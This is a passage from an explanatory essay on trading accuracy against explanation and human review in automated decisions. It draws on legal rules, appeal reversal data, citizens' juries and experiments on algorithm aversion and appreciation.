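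Lenders have a clearer duty to explain their decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator said that using a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from this duty. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. The credit agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

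These reasons help an applicant contest a decision more than they help change the next one. Official guidance on the Act lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. The applicant in the earlier example could learn that her income and a missed payment counted against her, but the bank would not have to tell her that another $10,000 would be enough.

| Rule | What the person gets | Where accuracy matters |
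|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Warnings to the judge and a chance to check the inputs | The court accepted different treatment of men and women because it made the scores more accurate |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | The right is the same however accurate the system is |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | The right is the same however accurate the system is |
| US credit law | The main reasons for a refusal | Lenders may use age in a scoring system only if it is statistically sound, and may not count old age against anyone |

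A more accurate model can help an institution justify what goes into a decision, but the institution still has a duty to explain the decision and to reconsider it.

### A human decision or a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that the legal right to a human decision should be replaced with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. He examines the main justifications for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports it in general. People are not reliably more accurate than machines, and they generalise from past cases as machines do. An official working through hundreds of files may also give a claimant little meaningful hearing or explanation. Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as sound predictions.

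A right to a good system would have helped Loomis, who could have asked why Wisconsin was using a tool that nobody had validated there. It would do less for the best history student, because a model can meet every reasonable standard across the country and still be wrong about her, and this right gives her no way to correct that mistake.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement in turn. Jurors who convict someone know that they could one day be tried themselves, whereas a machine could not be. This defence of human judgement does not depend on accuracy, and they expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken as machines improve.

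Their argument explains why many people would object to a flawless machine sending people to prison, but it is weaker for everyday decisions. A clerk who refuses a loan could be refused one too, but few applicants would accept a higher chance of a wrong refusal just to have their case decided by someone in that position. Even in court, the roles are less reversible than the argument requires, because judges seldom come from the same neighbourhoods as the people they sentence.

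Huq and his opponents disagree mainly about who should decide first. A well-tested machine could make the first decision and a person could hear the claimant's appeal. The GDPR provides roughly this arrangement when a contract or consent allows automation. Whether the claimant should want a human appeal depends on whether such appeals correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### Whether appeals make decisions more accurate

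Suppose a model refuses 200 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and a reviewer judges 80 percent of appeals correctly, whether the refusal was right or wrong. If all 200 appeal, the reviewer corrects 16 of the wrong refusals but also approves 36 people whom the model was right to refuse. Errors among the 200 rise from 20 to 40. Now suppose only 30 people appeal, half of whom were wrongly refused. The reviewer corrects 12 mistakes and makes three new ones, so errors fall from 20 to 11.

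If the reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, appeals reduce errors whenever more than a fifth of the people who appeal were wrongly refused. Applicants often know whether a debt is really theirs, so most of the people refused because of a clear mistake may well appeal. Giving applicants reasons also helps, because those who learn that the refusal was sound have less cause to appeal. A reviewer who receives a new document can also be right far more than 80 percent of the time, even if the model is more accurate than that reviewer on the original file.

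Reversal rates in real systems are often surprisingly high. KFF, an American health research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover about half of older Americans. It found that in 2023 insurers wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of these refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7 percent of the appealed refusals, at least in part.

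Out of every 1,000 refusals, 117 were appealed and about 96 were reversed. The share of refusals that were wrong could range from about 10 percent, if all 883 that were not appealed were correct, to almost all, if none of them were. The reversal rate can't narrow this range, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reversal also does not always correct a mistake, since a doctor may have sent a missing record that would have led to approval the first time. KFF's figures also combine refusals by people, simple rules and AI.

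A lawsuit filed in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital, has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their claim that more than 90 percent of appealed coverage refusals were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the 90 percent describes only about two in every 1,000 refusals. The low appeal rate is more worrying, because appeals can correct very few wrong refusals when so few patients file them. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

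Michigan avoided this problem by checking cases whether or not anyone had appealed. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system there accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often without human involvement. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated accusations and found that 93 percent were wrong. An insurer could estimate its own error rate much more cheaply by having reviewers check a few hundred randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed. It should also include some approvals, since people whom a model wrongly approves have no reason to complain.

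## How people respond when told that a model is more accurate

Philosophers who think people are owed reasons rarely say how much accuracy an institution should give up to provide them. In February 2019, 36 members of the public spent five days on that question in two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. A citizens' jury is a group that resembles the wider population and hears evidence, questions experts and discusses a policy problem before voting on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports what the jurors decided and why.

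The jurors compared three imaginary systems. The first was 75 percent accurate, worse than a human expert, and fully explained each decision. The second was 85 percent accurate, the same as an expert, and showed which facts mattered but not how. The third was 95 percent accurate, better than an expert, and explained nothing. After hearing one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations, the jurors chose a system for each of four tasks. The criminal justice task was to pick offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

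| Task | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The most accurate system makes five errors in 100 decisions, the second makes 15 and the least accurate makes 25. So 28 of the 36 jurors accepted at least ten more errors per 100 decisions about offenders to get some explanation, and 15 of them accepted 20 more.

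The jurors mostly wanted explanations when people could act on them. A rejected job applicant could use feedback to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on. But a stroke patient needs treatment quickly, and jurors noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. Of kidney transplants, one group said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in the medical cases, though some thought AI could correct the biases of individual police officers.

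Some jurors also questioned what accuracy meant outside medicine. They said there may be no single best person for a job, and one doubted that AI could judge anyone's potential to reoffend. A juror who doesn't believe the 95 percent figure has not really agreed to 20 extra errors, so the votes don't measure exactly how much accuracy jurors would give up for explanations.

The design may also have affected the votes. On the medical tasks, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. On the other two tasks, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice professionals, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's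 Office (ICO), helped commission the juries. Its report, *Project explAIn* (2019), acknowledges that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one, and says the organisers used the choice to find out how much explanations mattered to people.

No juror thought every AI decision needed an explanation, and only one wanted explanations where a human would not normally give one. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields. The jurors' reasons suggest that "healthcare" may be too broad a field for a single set of rules. The few who wanted some explanation in the kidney case thought it could help patients improve their chances of getting a transplant, much as feedback helps a job applicant.

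People who have not spent five days on the subject, as the jurors did, sound more hostile to AI decisions. In a YouGov survey for the RSA, a British charity, 60 percent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice. In a large survey of hospital patients on six continents, about 70 percent preferred explainable AI even if it was slightly less accurate, which is the opposite of what the jurors chose for medicine. But the jurors had seen that requiring an explanation would lead to many more errors, and the patients might also have chosen accuracy if the difference had been that large.

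### Choosing between medical visits

The juries show what a few well-informed people think. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) examined what affects the choices of many more, using a survey of 3,000 American adults. Participants were asked to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where an AI model would give an initial diagnosis from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of possible visits, with six features varied at random, and chose one visit from each pair. This gave 36,000 observations.

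| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
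| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the US drug and device regulator | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

A computer combined the features at random, so visits with and without a clinician were otherwise the same on average. If people chose visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason. People always chose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits. A difference of 18.4 points therefore means that they chose about 59 percent of the visits with a clinician and 41 percent of those without.

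This method shows how much weight people give each feature when they can't have everything. Asking them directly what matters would reveal less, since nearly everyone would say that accuracy, safety and a friendly doctor all do. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, accuracy outweighed every other feature.

That is true of the whole range, from a model worse than a general practitioner to one better than a specialist. But few hospitals would consider a model worse than a general practitioner. Replacing a model as good as a specialist with a better one would add only 7.7 points, less than half as much as having a clinician in the room. So these people cared much more about avoiding a bad model than about whether a good one was better than a specialist.

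Every visit in the survey used AI, so the results can't show how many people would choose AI over a doctor. They also can't show whether people still want a clinician when the model beats specialists, because each figure is an average over all the other features. People may choose differently when they have a real illness, or when the possible diagnosis is cancer. Respondents also had to take the description of the model as true, while a real patient might wonder who had tested it.

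*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people chose between AI and a doctor. They were substantially more likely to choose AI when they learned that it was accurate, or when their own doctor nudged them towards it. *AI as Doctors* (Chan and Cutler, 2026) describes a trial, due to finish in January 2027, that will ask 2,400 people how much cheaper an AI consultation would have to be for them to choose it over a visit to a doctor. Some will read that the AI did better than average on US medical licensing exams, and others that it scored in the top 10 percent. The difference between the discounts the two groups require will measure how much the extra accuracy is worth to them.

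### Before and after seeing a model's mistakes

A physician who uses a model every day will see it make mistakes, though patients seldom do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that seeing a model make mistakes can make people less willing to use it, even when it performs better than they do.

In five experiments, people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, some people practised and saw how far off their own forecasts were, some saw how far off the model's were, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

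Four experiments compared people who had seen the model's forecasts with people who had not, and in all four, those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. Of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones, 83 percent saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen its results. When people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, they were off by about eight places on average and the model by about four, yet seeing their own larger errors did not significantly put them off their own forecasts.

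People had good reason to lose some confidence in the model. Those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. But they also expected to get about 17 right themselves, and people got about two. The sensible response was to lower both expectations and still choose the model. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own.

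A hospital that tells its physicians only that a model is "more accurate than you" may therefore leave them disappointed when it makes mistakes. It might do better to tell them that the model will miss one abnormal scan in ten and that they miss four in ten. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, but it would correct physicians' expectations of both the model and themselves.

Many writers cite this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which it doesn't show. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found nearly the opposite in people who had not seen an algorithm fail. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds, and could then change their guess. Some thought the advice came from other people and some thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each person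 moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

When people guessing a man's weight were given advice, those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from people. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163, moving 45 percent would mean changing the guess to 152. The man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further.

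Logg and her colleagues then used the airline task with people who had seen no forecasts. 88 percent chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66 percent chose it over their own. So part of the apparent distrust of algorithms is people's confidence in their own judgment. The two papers are consistent, because people in the earlier experiments who had not seen the model's results did not avoid it either.

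The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, and people may well feel differently about their doctor. Professionals may also respond differently from the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 70 people who worked in US national security, most of whom made forecasts for their job. These professionals gave less weight to advice from any source than lay people did, and they forecast less accurately than lay people who had an algorithm's advice. The study is better evidence that experts give algorithms less weight than that doing so makes them less accurate, because the accuracy score came from only three forecasts and the advice was badly wrong on one of them.

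Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) compared how a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy affect whether people follow it. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, and could use a model's predictions. They followed the model more when told it was more accurate, but the stated accuracy mattered less after they had seen how well the model did. It is sensible to give a claim about accuracy less weight after seeing the model's results, as long as people see enough cases. For example, a physician who sees a model get three scans wrong in a week has learned very little about whether it is right 90 percent of the time.

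People may also fail to act on an accuracy figure they believe. In 2023, Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and Ujwal Gadiraju told participants how accurate a system was at predicting whether borrowers would repay, and tried to make the figure clearer with analogies. This did not help participants judge when to follow the system. The researchers suspect that participants relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability. If so, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the model's.

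*In Praise of Computation* describes preliminary results in which people were about equally divided between preferring a human decision-maker and preferring an algorithm. When they learned something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not change their preference.

### Capable but impersonal

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why people prefer AI in some experiments and humans in others. They combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, and proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to require attention to a person's particular characteristics. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50, a medium one.

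MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people favour AI for some tasks, such as fraud detection, but resist it for others, such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Lu thinks people want a doctor or a recruiter to see them as unique, and doubt that AI can.

The paper's supplement breaks the results down further. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outlying results. Negative numbers mean that people preferred humans.

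| | Task seems impersonal | Task seems personal |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

For personal tasks, people preferred humans about as strongly when AI seemed more capable as when it seemed less so. If that is right, a hospital can't persuade patients to accept its model just by showing that it is more accurate. But the figure of −0.43 comes from only 14 groups of participants. The results also vary so much that a new study of a task in the top left cell could easily find a preference for humans.

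The analysis doesn't directly test what happens when people learn that a model is more accurate. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed at each task and how personal the task was. The participants may have disagreed with these ratings, and most had not seen a comparison like those the juries saw. Many of the studies are about restaurant robots, news articles, and other subjects where accuracy is a minor concern or hard to define. All the papers in the supplement's list date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

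These results are compatible with the juries' strong preference for the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes. The jurors were choosing between AI systems, as were the people with the imaginary rash, and someone can want the most accurate AI available and still prefer a doctor to any AI.

### When resistance is a mistake

None of these findings shows what people ought to accept. Nine in ten patients might be happy with a model's diagnosis because they thought the model never made mistakes, which some of the people ranking states came close to believing. Their acceptance would then be as poorly justified as giving up on a model after one error.

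Rejecting a more accurate model is clearly a mistake when it defeats the person's own aim. The participants in Dietvorst's experiments only had to earn as much as possible, and those who chose their own forecasts over the model's usually earned less. No other value was at stake that could justify the loss. A physician who wants only to find as many cancers as possible makes the same mistake by dropping a better model after seeing it miss one.

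Other people resist because they doubt the claim. A patient who hears that a model is "better than specialists" might reasonably ask which specialists it beat, and on which patients. A hospital can find that a model does much worse than its maker reported, as happened with the sepsis model. The patient may be wrong about the model but isn't irrational, and better evidence should change their mind.

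People who object to a model because of their values can keep objecting however strong the evidence that it is more accurate. Suppose a loan officer makes 20 wrong decisions in 100 and a model makes 10. An applicant who prefers the officer because she thinks he is more accurate should change her mind when she sees these figures. But if she prefers him because he will listen to her, she can accept the figures and still prefer him. She is accepting a higher risk of a wrong decision in order to be heard, and evidence about accuracy can't show that this choice is wrong.

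The two kinds of reason are often mixed. Some patients want a doctor because they think AI can't take account of what is unusual about them, but they may be wrong about what the model does. Some of the jurors who wanted offenders to be given explanations expected the explanations to reduce reoffending, which researchers could test. If explanations had no such effect, those jurors would have to decide whether they still wanted them.

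Some responses depend on who made the decision and not on its content. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found this with assessments that differed only in whether a human or an algorithm had supposedly made them. If fairness depends only on what an assessment contains, these people were mistaken. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, and anyone who agrees has a reason to treat the two differently, at least in a criminal court.

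People's attitudes are most useful on questions that accuracy can't settle, such as how many false alarms to accept for one more detected cancer. The choices of well-informed people may be the best evidence available on such questions, but a majority can't decide for everyone. Thirty-three of the 36 jurors would do without explanations for kidney matching, but a patient who wants to know why she is still waiting may have a good claim to an answer.

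It also matters who bears the risk of a less accurate choice. A patient who insists on a less accurate physician mostly takes the extra risk herself, and a hospital can usually let her. The jurors who chose the least accurate system for offenders were accepting errors that would harm other people, including offenders wrongly sent to be prosecuted and the victims of those wrongly spared prosecution. The jurors would need to give those people a better reason than feeling more comfortable with the system.
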